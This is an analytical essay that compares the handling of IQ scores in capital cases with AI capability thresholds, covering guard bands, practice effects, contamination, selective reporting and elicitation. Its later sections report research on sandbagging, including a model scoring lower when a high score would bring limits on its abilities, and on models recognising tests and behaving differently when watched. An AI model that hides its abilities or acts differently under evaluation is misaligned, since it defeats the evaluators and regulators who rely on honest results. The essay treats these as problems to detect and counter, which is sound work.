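Several cautious steps in a row can add up to a threshold that nobody intended. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, includes several such steps. A developer first sets trigger scores on cheap benchmarks, well below those of human experts, and tests more thoroughly once a model reaches any of them. The thorough tests can use tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity itself, and the developer must try as hard to get good results as a malicious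 user would. If it can't then rule out the capability with a safety margin, it must add safeguards or stop.

Safety margins that are each sensible can add up to an excessive one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true success rate of 60 percent. The policy's writers set the line at 50 to be safe, the testers add a guard band down to 42, and a manager asks for an early warning at 35. If the company then treats the warning as a trigger, the full duties would apply about 87 percent of the time to a model with a true rate of 40 percent, which is 20 points below the dangerous level. Nobody could tell from the policy how cautious it was. The five-point margin in *Hall* raised a similar problem, because it amounted to 2.3 standard errors on Hall's test, more than either customary choice.

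The remedy is to keep the line at the best estimate of where the danger begins and put the whole allowance for error into one published guard band. Independent errors should also be combined before anyone sets the margin, because they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Three independent errors of 5 points each combine to √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7 points, whereas adding them would give 15. Errors with a common cause can add up in full, so a developer would have to justify treating any errors as independent.

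A rule with a guard band can still be precise. Duties that begin at 41.8 percent are as predictable for a developer as duties that begin at 50 percent. A rule becomes vague when it uses phrases such as "sufficiently far below", which let the company decide the band's width after it has seen the score.

Anthropic's experience suggests a more serious version of the objection. The company found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting others to act. If it applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, governments can learn little from those safeguards about whether the danger is real.

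One solution is to publish two values. METR's template asks developers for the score below which they are confident that a model lacks the capability, and for their best estimate of the score a dangerous model would get. In the 100-task example, a regulator could clear a model that scores below 41.8 percent and treat one that scores above 58.2 percent as shown to be over the line. A model that scores between those values would have safeguards because it might be over the line, and its developer would have to state that reason.

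## Repeated testing and practice effects

Testing again, the natural response when a score falls too close to a threshold, can inflate the score. People usually score a few points higher on a second IQ test even if they are no more intelligent, a rise that psychologists call a *practice effect*. Averaging several results reduces random error, which can push a score either way, but leaves much of the practice effect in place because practice pushes scores up on average.

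A language model does not retain earlier tests, but its developer can train it on the questions. AI scores can therefore rise with practice too, although some of the rise may reflect a real change in what the model can do.

### Why a second IQ score is usually higher

*Ethical Implications of Practice Effects on Mental Retardation Claims in Capital Cases* (Ray, 2009) reviews the research for psychologists who test prisoners. People remember both methods and some of the answers. Someone who has worked out how to copy a pattern with coloured blocks will do it faster the next time, and many such tasks give bonus points for speed. Vocabulary questions produce the smallest gains on retesting.

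Test publishers measure the effect by testing the same people twice. The figures below come from Ray and from Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

| Test | Time between sittings | Average gain in full IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler adult scale, revised edition | 2 to 7 weeks | 6 to 7 points |
| Wechsler, third edition | About 5 weeks | 3.2 to 5.7 points |
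| Wechsler, fourth edition | About 3 weeks | 3.9 to 5.0 points |
| Wechsler, fifth edition | About 4 weeks | 2.3 to 3.7 points |
| Stanford-Binet, fifth edition | 5 to 8 days | 2 to 4 points |
| Beta-III (a nonverbal group test) | 2 to 12 weeks | 7 points |

The ranges mostly reflect age, since older people tend to gain less. The kind of question matters even more than age. *Practice effects on the WAIS-III across 3- and 6-month intervals* (Basso, Carona and colleagues, 2002) found that 51 young adults gained about 3 points on the verbal scale and 11 on the nonverbal one when retested. The gains were similar after three months and six.

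Averages also hide large differences between people. In the publisher's study of the fifth Wechsler edition, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.93. If scores at both sittings have a standard deviation of 15, the standard deviation of the change is:

15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.93)) ≈ 5.6 points

With an average gain of 3.7 points, about 95 percent of people would change by between −7 and +15 points. Part of that spread is measurement error, but a psychologist who sees only one person's two scores cannot separate that error from the practice effect.

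People with low scores may gain less. Ray describes a study in which people took the Wechsler test four times at two-week intervals, and those with average or above-average scores improved more than those with low-average scores. The publishers' averages may therefore overstate the gain for a prisoner near the cutoff. But Ray points out that even a small gain can matter there, because three points would turn a 69 into a 72.

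Most of the gain from practice comes at the first retest. In *The impact of therapy for childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia on intelligence quotients*, a report on a British medical trial, healthy children taking their first, second and third tests had average IQs of 101, 106 and 109. These were different groups of children, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. The leukaemia report cites earlier work in which a gap of 6 to 12 months was enough to remove it. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of surgical patients, cites evidence that it can last up to seven years. Ray advises waiting at least a year before repeating most IQ tests, or six months for the Stanford-Binet, and using a different test if the wait has to be shorter.

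Winter and colleagues describe a death row prisoner they call Justin C., who took seven Wechsler tests between the ages of 10 and 32. His nonverbal score rose from 74 on the first test to 86 nine months later and 98 by age 20. After a 12-year break, it was 77. His full score rose from 72 to a high of 87, then fell to 73. Winter and colleagues attribute the high scores to practice, but they don't trust the final 73 either, because a prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly.

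### Atkins's later scores

Daryl Atkins scored 59 on an IQ test in 1998. He later scored 74, four points above Virginia's cutoff, according to The Week's *Intelligence on trial*. A February 2005 *New York Times* story, quoted on the blog iSteve, dates that test to 2004 and adds that the prosecution's expert then measured his IQ at 76. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Virginia Insists on Execution Even in Close Case of Mental Retardation* (2005) reports that he scored 67 on another later test.

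The psychologist Evan Nelson thought the litigation had helped raise Atkins's score. He said that constant contact with lawyers had given Atkins more intellectual stimulation in prison than he had received in his late teens. This explanation differs from a practice effect because, if years of legal discussion had improved Atkins's reasoning, the higher score would have been partly accurate.

Practice alone is unlikely to explain Atkins's rise from 59 to 74. If each test had a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Even after subtracting 5 points for practice, chance would produce a rise of the remaining 10 points or more only about once in 100 cases. Either one of the scores was badly wrong for another reason, or Atkins had changed. Chance or practice could easily explain the further two-point rise to 76.

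In August 2005 a jury decided that Atkins was not intellectually disabled, according to JURIST's *VA jury says killer at center of US high court case mentally fit* (2005). The Virginia Supreme Court found two errors in that trial, including the admission of a prosecution expert's testimony, as Justice Cynthia Kinser explained in *Daryl Renard Atkins v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2006). Atkins received a life sentence in January 2008 because of misconduct by prosecutors, according to *Avoiding Atkins v. Virginia* (2008), so his case ended without settling what his rising scores meant.

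### How courts have treated retests

Oklahoma's highest criminal court reduced the problem in 2002 by requiring an IQ of 70 or below on at least one recognised test. Read literally, this rule lets a prisoner rely on a low first score even after a higher retest. Ray still worried that a higher retest could hurt prisoners in Oklahoma, and that prosecutors in states with strict cutoffs might ask for several tests close together.

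In *In re Cathey*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals considered a related correction, for tests with outdated norms. Judge Cochran wrote that retesting the prisoner with a newer test was preferable to subtracting points from the old score. Judges could treat outdated norms as a general reason to doubt a score, much like depression or poor concentration. A court that took the same view of practice effects would leave experts to estimate their size. But a retest meant to correct for outdated norms can itself introduce a practice effect.

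Practice can make an IQ score overestimate someone's intelligence. Joseph Smith had taken five IQ tests, but the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 opinions in his case do not mention practice effects. Justice Alito quoted a psychiatrist's view that there is "no reason why" an IQ score would overestimate someone's intelligence. Justice Sotomayor cited an expert who warned against assuming that people can never score above their true IQ.

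None of these decisions specified how many points to subtract for practice. Researchers proposed a standard deduction of 5 points in 1980, but Winter and colleagues note that the profession still has no fixed figure, although the main diagnostic manuals tell examiners to account for practice. A single figure would be hard to defend, because the average gain on the newest Wechsler test is 3.7 points for a 30-year-old but 2.3 for a 75-year-old, and both figures apply only to retests after about a month.

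### Contamination and training for the test

The IQ cases do not concern AI, so the comparison from here on is an inference. The closest counterpart to remembering the answers is *contamination*, which means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. This can happen by accident when people post a public test online and a developer collects the page.

Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a certain kind of task, but 15 of the 100 tasks in the test were in its training data and it has memorised their answers. Its expected score is:

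15 + (0.40 × 85) = 49 percent

If the threshold is 50 percent and duties begin at 41.8 percent, contamination alone would trigger them. If the tester knew which tasks had leaked, it could drop them and get an estimate of about 40 percent.

Researchers can measure contamination by writing new questions that match an existing test and comparing models' scores on the two sets. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce the original questions tended to drop further. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

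A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on relevant tasks, so the newer models' higher scores had come mostly from better preparation for the tests.

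Both kinds of practice raise scores, so they tend to cause false triggers of a capability threshold. The greater danger is that a developer will use practice as an excuse. A company whose model scores 55 percent could blame contamination and argue that the true figure is below 50, just as a prisoner's lawyer could blame practice for a score of 74. The company should have to support that argument with results from new questions.

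### Choosing among many results

A developer can also run a test several times and publish only the result it prefers, which on a public leaderboard is usually the highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

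When a high test score triggers safety duties, the developer would usually prefer the lowest result. Consider a model with a true success rate of 50 percent on a 100-task test, where the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain success. Scores from repeated runs on the same tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The lowest of ten runs would average 43.7 percent and the highest 56.3 percent. If duties began at 41.8 percent, a developer that reported one run would avoid them about 5 percent of the time, while one that reported the lowest of ten would avoid them about 30 percent of the time.

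Counting the best of several attempts at a single task can be reasonable, because a criminal who gets a useless answer from a model can ask again. If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That figure is relevant if the criminal can recognise the right answer or easily try them all, but less relevant if each failed attempt ruins a month of laboratory work. A policy should specify the number of attempts based on the threat, before anyone sees the results.

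Repeated tuning is harder to detect than picking one result. A developer changes the model or its instructions, runs the test, keeps the change if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeats. Some of the changes it keeps will have worked only by luck or only on that test's questions. A developer could tune a model to refuse the exact questions on a safety test and leave its dangerous ability almost intact, so the reported score would be too low.

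Reusing a test does not always distort results much. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of an image recognition test that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent, but the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new test rather than to repeated use of the old one.

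### Telling an artefact from a real gain

The analogy with IQ fails when practice teaches a model the dangerous skill itself. Psychologists treat a practice gain as an error because a person who gets faster at arranging blocks does not usually get better at managing everyday life. But a model trained on thousands of problems about growing viruses may have become better at helping people grow them. The threshold concerns that ability, however the model acquired it, so subtracting the gain would hide the ability the test was meant to detect.

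The way to tell the difference is to check whether the gain carries over to new tasks. Because new tasks may be harder, as they were in the image study, the tester also needs a reference model that has had no chance to practise on either version:

practice artefact ≈ (old score − new score) for the model − (old score − new score) for the reference

Suppose the model scores 60 percent on the old tasks and 48 percent on the new ones, while the reference scores 40 and 35 percent. The new version seems to be 5 points harder, which leaves 7 points of the model's 12-point drop unexplained. With 100 independent tasks in each version, the standard error of that 7-point estimate is about 10 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks in each, the standard error is about 3 points and the 95 percent range runs from roughly 1 to 13. A drop on a small set of new tasks is therefore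 weak evidence for discounting a high score.

The new tasks also have to differ from the old ones in the right way. Winter and colleagues argue that practice on one Wechsler scale raises scores on the others, so a gain that carries over to a similar test may still come from familiarity. For AI, a tester could use tasks at increasing distances from the original test:

| Where the gain appears | Likely explanation |
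|---|---|
| Only on the old questions | The model memorised answers |
| Also on new questions in the same format | The model learned the format, a narrow skill or both |
| Also on different kinds of task, including realistic work | The model gained a broader ability |

Even memorised answers can be dangerous. If a test asks for a secret step in making a toxin and the model has memorised it, the model's score may overstate its reasoning ability, but the model can still give that step to a user. A developer should be able to discount contaminated questions only when the answers would not help an attacker.

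### Procedures for repeat testing

These findings support keeping some test questions secret from developers. An outside tester could hold the questions and use only some of them in each test. Running questions on a developer's computers can expose them, so the developer would also have to agree not to save them or train on them. A developer that learns which questions its model failed can also tune the model to those questions, so for a routine check, the tester could report only the overall score.

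Repeat tests also need alternate forms, which are different sets of questions of about equal difficulty. If one form is 5 points harder than another, switching forms can change a score by as much as the standard error of a 100-task test. Testers can check for this by giving both forms to the same older models. IQ examiners have a limited version of alternate forms, since the fourth Wechsler edition lets them replace up to two subtests in the full score, although its manual warns that this can increase measurement error. New questions prevent people from recalling answers, but people may still benefit from knowing the type of task, so AI tests should vary the format as well.

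Developers should fix the number of runs and the rule for combining their results in advance. If the plan is to average ten runs, they should report the average and all ten results. They can repeat a run that fails because of a software fault, but they should record the fault and keep the original output.

Someone needs to record every run of a model's test. A 2006 review cited by Ray found that no state law required psychologists retesting a prisoner to contact earlier examiners so that they could avoid repeating the same test. For AI, the record should list the model version, questions, instructions, tools and results of every run, including abandoned ones, and note whether the results influenced later training. Without this record, a regulator who receives a score of 44 percent cannot tell whether the developer ran the test once or chose the lowest of ten results.

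## Scores that are too low because of weak effort or hidden ability

Weak effort lowers scores, whereas practice and contamination raise them. Prisoners and developers can both benefit from a low score, and they can get one without openly cheating. A prisoner can give up when the questions get hard, and a developer can stop after trying one simple prompt. An AI model may also perform below its ability, regardless of what its developer wants.

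The standard error does not reveal this problem, because a test-taker who holds back at every sitting lowers the average itself.

### *Moore v. Texas*

The leading ruling on suspected weak effort is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* (2017). A jury sentenced Bobby James Moore to death for fatally shooting a store clerk during a robbery in 1980. At 13, Moore had not understood the days of the week, and he left school after failing every subject in ninth grade. After a hearing in 2014, a Texas judge relied on six IQ scores averaging 70.66 and found him intellectually disabled.

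The state's highest criminal court disagreed and rejected five of Moore's seven scores as unreliable. Two came from neuropsychological tests and two from group tests. The fifth was a 59 from 2013, which the examiner considered invalid because of signs of poor effort. That left a 78 from 1973, with a range of 73 to 83, and a 74 from 1989, with a range of 69 to 79.

Only the second range included 70, and the Texas court disregarded its lower end. Moore had taken that test on death row, where he was withdrawn and depressed, and he had a history of failing in school. The court also thought that facing the death penalty gave him a motive to score low. It concluded that his real IQ was above 70.

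The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Moore. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that other sources of imprecision in testing a particular person "cannot narrow the test-specific standard-error range". Because that range extended below 70, the Texas court had to consider how Moore coped with daily life.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the Texas court had handled the IQ scores properly. Unlike Florida in *Hall*, it had started from the full range and then asked where in it Moore's IQ probably fell. Moore's own experts had agreed that depression and poor effort can lower a score. Roberts also cited clinical guidance that treats mood and motivation as sources of error.

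Each side was partly right about the statistics. Evidence of depression should raise the estimate of Moore's IQ, as Roberts argued, but nobody knew how much depression had lowered his score. Suppose the range of 69 to 79 extends two standard errors of 2.5 points each on either side of 74, and the best guess is that depression lowered Moore's score by 3 points, with a standard error of 3. The estimate rises to 77, but its standard error also rises, to √(2.5² + 3²), or about 3.9 points. The new range is 69 to 85. Its lower end has barely moved, so Moore would still get his hearing.

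Two of the Texas court's reasons were weak. Someone with an intellectual disability would be expected to fail at school, so failing is poor evidence that a low score is wrong. There was also less reason to fake a low score in 1989, 13 years before *Atkins*, because a low score did not then rule out execution.

### Whether errors mostly push scores down

Justice Alito returned to the subject in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm* opinions, in a part of his dissent that only Justice Clarence Thomas joined. He listed things that tend to lower IQ scores: lack of cooperation, anxiety, poor sleep, other mental disorders and *malingering* (faking or exaggerating a problem). He concluded that when a person has several scores, the higher ones are usually a better guide.

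Justice Sotomayor replied that experts disagree about this. She cited a professional association for intellectual disability, which argued that when all of a person's scores are close to the cutoff, the true score may be even lower. The association based this on regression to the mean, which usually implies the opposite for a single score. If a randomly chosen person scores 72 on a test with a reliability of 0.96, the best estimate of the true score is about 73, slightly closer to the average of 100. The argument works better for several low scores together, since scoring low on every test is rarer than scoring low on one.

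A stronger reply is that scores can be too high because of practice, lucky guesses or generous marking. Alito also assumed that scores form a bell curve around the true IQ, so half of all scores are too high. If anxiety lowers most of a person's scores, it also lowers their true IQ, which is only the average of those scores.

Alito's argument makes more sense if it concerns a person's ability at full effort. People can easily score below that ability, but they can score above it only through luck or flaws in the test. A capability threshold also concerns what a model can do at its best, because a determined attacker will try to draw out its full ability.

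### Tests of effort

Psychologists look for malingering with *effort tests*, which seem hard but are easy for most people who try. In a common design, the examiner shows someone 50 simple pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the person saw before. Someone who guesses every time will get about 25 right, and has less than a 2 percent chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

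Most people who fake are less obvious, so examiners use a much higher passing score. But people who really do have low intelligence may then fail even when they try. Andy Dean, Tara Victor and colleagues examined 189 clinic patients for *The Relationship of IQ to Effort Test Performance* (2008). None was involved in a lawsuit or seeking disability benefits, so they had little reason to fake. Those with IQs of 70 to 79 still failed 17 percent of the effort measures, and those with IQs of 60 to 69 failed 44 percent.

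If 100 prisoners have IQ scores in the 60s and 20 of them are faking, an effort test that catches 80 percent of the fakers and wrongly flags 44 percent of the others will flag 16 fakers and about 35 honest prisoners. More than two-thirds of the prisoners who fail the test will have been trying. A failed effort test is therefore weak evidence that a prisoner near the cutoff is faking, unless the psychologist has checked the test's error rate among people with similar IQs.

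Older records can help because they may predate the motive to fake. Moore's score of 78 and two of Joseph Smith's scores came from childhood. A regulator could make a similar comparison for AI, although this is an inference. If a company advertises a model's excellent biology results and then reports a poor score on a related safety test, it should have to explain the difference.

### Why a capability score is usually a lower bound

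*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Solving a task shows that a model can do it, barring luck, memorised answers and marking errors, but failing shows only that the model failed with the instructions and tools it was given. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, prompts and the tools and systems connected to it.

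Refusals can lower a model's score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 46 of the other 80. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 46 percent, but the model solved 57.5 percent of the tasks it attempted. If it could have solved all the tasks it refused, its ability would be 66 percent. An attacker who gets around the refusals can use whatever ability they hid, so a capability test should distinguish refusals from failures. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists this distinction among the practices that make comparisons between models more accurate. It also recommends testing the same skill with several wordings, because a model may fail one and answer another.

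The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could score with better elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The further training involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. On those figures, one good technique could use up most or all of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first safety policy.

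These figures are old, and developers now build many of the same techniques into their models before release, so the remaining gap may be smaller. An average gap can also be misleading for a particular model, since METR found that changing the test software can matter much more for some models than for others.

### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model or its developer intends it. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues showed that developers could make leading models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. A regulator who saw only those scores might conclude that such a model was capable but harmless.

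Models have also underperformed without being told to. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right on an arithmetic test when a high score was desirable, but 34 percent when a high score would have led to limits on its abilities. The researchers designed the test to see whether this could happen, so the result does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

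Detecting sandbagging is difficult, but recovering the hidden ability may be easier. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues had one team prepare several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team try to identify the sandbagging ones. The second team could not do so reliably, but further training on as little as one correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging.

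A regulator has less need than a court to determine why a score was too low. If brief training raises a model's score from 40 to 60 percent, the model needs the safeguards that go with 60 percent, whether it was hiding the ability or the first testers did a poor job. A court that suspects malingering has to decide whether the prisoner was faking, because nobody can train him to reveal his full ability.

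### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it has some idea of when it is being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that a research lab had found Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This figure does not show how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. A tester would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility in ordinary use. If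 it did so 90 percent of the time, it would be poor at telling tests apart from real work.

Two studies from November 2026 examined whether such suspicions change what models do:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post, added one line to a task to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author called the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.
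- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all six behaved *less* safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

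Both studies concern behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about capability tests. They show that awareness of a test can change a result in either direction, so a regulator cannot correct for it by always adding the same number of points. Models that misunderstand a capability test might also fail it for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Testers learn about these suspicions largely from models' written reasoning, which may become less reliable as evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

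### A one-sided allowance

Applying *Moore* to AI is an inference, and here the upper end of the range needs protecting. A developer whose model scores 46 percent, with a range of 36 to 56, should not be able to dismiss the part above 50 by arguing that something about this particular test makes scores that high unlikely.

Weak elicitation justifies going further and moving the whole estimate up. Unlike random error, it pushes scores mainly in one direction. If *p* is the measured score, *E* the estimated elicitation gap and *s* the uncertainty in that estimate, then:

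best estimate = *p* + *E*

standard error = √(SE² + *s*²)

Suppose the model that solved 46 of 100 tasks has an estimated gap of 6 points, give or take 3. The best estimate becomes 52 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 41 to 63. The probability that the model is above a 50 percent threshold rises from 21 to 63 percent.

The table shows where duties would have to begin to keep the chance of missing a model exactly at the line to 5 percent.

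| Independent tasks | Random error only | With a gap of 6 points, give or take 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.8 percent | 34.4 percent |
| 400 | 45.9 percent | 37.6 percent |
| 10,000 | 49.2 percent | 39.0 percent |

Adding tasks nearly eliminates the random error but leaves most of the elicitation allowance. Developers should therefore publish the two figures separately, even though both belong in the same guard band. Otherwise, a developer could narrow its band by running thousands of easy automated tasks without trying harder to bring out the model's ability.

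The 6 points in this example are invented, and a real allowance should come from measurement. A developer could have a second team spend another few weeks on elicitation and record how much the score rises. If successive rounds give 38, 44, 46 and 46.5 percent, the gains are shrinking and a small allowance may be enough. If they give 30, 38 and 46 percent, the testers stopped too soon.

A regulator could also set minimum standards for any test that a developer uses to show that its model is below a threshold:

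- The developer tests a version of the model with as few refusals as possible, and reports any remaining refusals separately from failures.
- The model gets tools and test software at least as good as those available to its likely users, including malicious ones.
- Testers try several wordings and give the model some further training on similar tasks, while keeping the final test questions out of that training.
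- The developer records how much staff time and compute went into elicitation, and why the testers stopped.
- Someone reads a sample of the failed attempts to check for broken tools, misunderstood instructions and signs of deliberate failure.

Developers can supplement test scores with evidence from outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and real use, in addition to running fixed tests. If users regularly get a model to do things it failed to do in testing, the test score was too low.

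A regulator could reward effort by starting with a large default allowance, such as 15 points, and reducing it for developers that meet the standards and measure their own gap. Under Moore's rule alone, a developer has no reason to look for hidden ability, because finding it can only raise the score. With a default allowance, careless testing would put a developer at a disadvantage, because the full allowance would still apply.

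Elicitation can also go too far, because with enough training, testers would be teaching the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. How much training a test should include depends on who else could do that training. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest resources can train it further, so the test should include that training. If users can reach the model only through the company's service, and the company's security can prevent theft of the weights, the test can leave out training that no outsider could carry out.

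## Keeping the scale up to date

An IQ test with an out-of-date scale can give a prisoner a misleading score even if the test is well made, he has never seen it before, and he tries his hardest. An IQ of 100 means average performance among a particular group of people at a particular time. Publishers set the scale by *norming* the test, which means giving it to a large sample that resembles the national population and defining the sample's average as 100. For the fifth edition of the Wechsler adult scale, the publisher tested 2,020 people between February 2023 and January 2024. The scale then stays the same until the next edition, which usually comes 10 to 15 years later.

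Americans' average performance on IQ tests rose for most of the past century. Psychologists call this trend the *Flynn effect*, after the political scientist James Flynn. Someone who takes a test with old norms gets a score that is too high, because the reference group did worse than people today would. The usual correction is 0.3 points for each year since the norming:

corrected score = observed score − (0.3 × years since norming)

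A man who scores 74 on a test with 15-year-old norms has a corrected score of 74 − 4.5, or 69.5, which is just below a cutoff of 70.

Old norms also change how many people fall under a cutoff. When the norms are new, about 2.3 percent of people score 70 or below. After 20 years of rising performance, the average score on those norms is 106, and about 0.8 percent of people score 70 or below. A new edition of the test then nearly triples the number who score that low, although nobody's ability has changed.

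Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci found this pattern in American schools in 2003. According to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*, diagnoses of intellectual disability among children reached their lowest point near the end of a test edition's use and rebounded sharply when a harder edition replaced it. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* used records from nine school districts to follow individual children. Their scores dropped substantially when schools retested them on a newly normed edition, but rose very slightly when schools reused the same edition.

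### How large the correction should be

The main American professional association for intellectual disability recommends 3 points per decade. Other estimates are lower. A 2014 meta-analysis by Lisa Trahan and colleagues put the American rise at 2.31 points per decade. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, covered almost 4 million people in 31 countries. It found an average worldwide rise of 2.8 points per decade in full IQ scores, but the gains had slowed in recent decades. In *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* (2010), Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann noted that scores had already stopped rising in Norway and Sweden and begun to fall in Denmark.

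The newest American evidence comes from 186 people who took both the fourth and fifth Wechsler editions, about a month apart. Winter and colleagues report that the group averaged 101.6 on the old test and 99.7 on the new one. The two sets of norms are about 16 years apart, so the rise in scores was only 1.2 points per decade. A second comparison, of 98 people aged 16, gave the same rate.

| Assumed rise per decade | Correction for 15-year-old norms | Corrected score for a man who scored 74 |
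|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.5 | 69.5 |
| 2.31 points | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| 1.2 points | 1.8 | 72.2 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the drop to 1.2 points per decade. Scores on the two editions correlated at 0.92, so the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of about 0.4, and the 95 percent range for the rate is roughly 0.7 to 1.7. But the publisher also cut the full score from ten subtests to seven, which Winter and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the change.

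The right rate also depends on the period over which the norms aged. Comparisons of the third and fourth editions found a rise of 2.6 to 2.8 points per decade, so a court considering a test from 2005 has little reason to use 1.2. The lower rate matters for people who took the fourth edition long after it was normed in 2007 and 2008.

Winter and colleagues describe one such prisoner, whom they call Jerome D. In 2024 he scored 80 on the fourth edition, in a state that requires a corrected IQ of 75 or below. Subtracting 5 points for outdated norms lowered his score to 75. At 1.2 points per decade, the correction would have been 2 points, and he would not have qualified.

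A single national rate may also be wrong for people near the cutoff. In a study of more than 10,000 adolescents that Winter and colleagues cite, scores on a reasoning test rose by 3.5 points per decade among those with IQs above 130, but fell by 4.9 points among those with IQs below 70. If prisoners followed the same pattern, a correction would have to add points. Evidence from adults, however, suggests subtracting points. In a group of 49 adults with low IQs, the average was 3.1 points lower on the fourth Wechsler edition than on the third, similar to the drop in the general population. That group was small, but its members were closer in age to the prisoners and took the tests that courts use.

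### The split among courts

American courts disagree about whether to correct a prisoner's score. Chief Judge Dubina's opinion in *Thomas v. Allen* (2010) lists decisions on both sides. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider evidence of the Flynn effect. An Ohio court required judges to consider such evidence but let them decide whether to use it. In *Bowling v. Commonwealth* (2005), Kentucky's highest court held that judges could consider neither outdated norms nor the standard error, because the state's statute set the cutoff at 70. *Hall* has since barred courts from ignoring the standard error in this way.

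*Thomas* was an Alabama case. Kenneth Glenn Thomas had IQ scores of 56 at age 9, 68 at 13, 64 at 14, 74 at 16 and 77 at 18. A federal judge lowered his scores to correct for outdated norms and found him intellectually disabled, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Both sides accepted that the Flynn effect was real and disagreed only about how much to adjust one person's score. But *Thomas* is weak support for correcting scores, because the appeals court asked only whether the judge had clearly erred, and it thought Thomas would have qualified as intellectually disabled without the correction.

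In Judge Cochran's 2014 opinion in *Ex parte Cathey*, a Texas appeals court rejected subtracting points from an IQ score and preferred retesting. Eric Cathey had scored 77 before his murder trial. The trial judge subtracted 5.4 points for outdated norms and another 5 for measurement error, and concluded that his true IQ might be as low as 66.6. Flynn himself had testified that any competent psychologist who inherited a school score that was ten years obsolete would throw it out and test again.

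The trial judge had combined two different kinds of error. Outdated norms push scores up, so correcting for them lowers the estimate, here to 71.6. Measurement error can raise or lower a score, so the estimate needs a range around it, here from 66.6 to 76.6. If the 5 points represent two standard errors, the chance that Cathey's true score was 70 or below was about 26 percent. Under *Hall*, that range would entitle him to present further evidence, but it falls well short of proof.

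Retesting is a good remedy only when the score is recent. A prisoner must show that his disability began before he was 18, and Kenneth Thomas can't now take a newer test as a nine-year-old. For old records, a court has to correct the score, discount it less precisely, or accept a number it knows is inflated.

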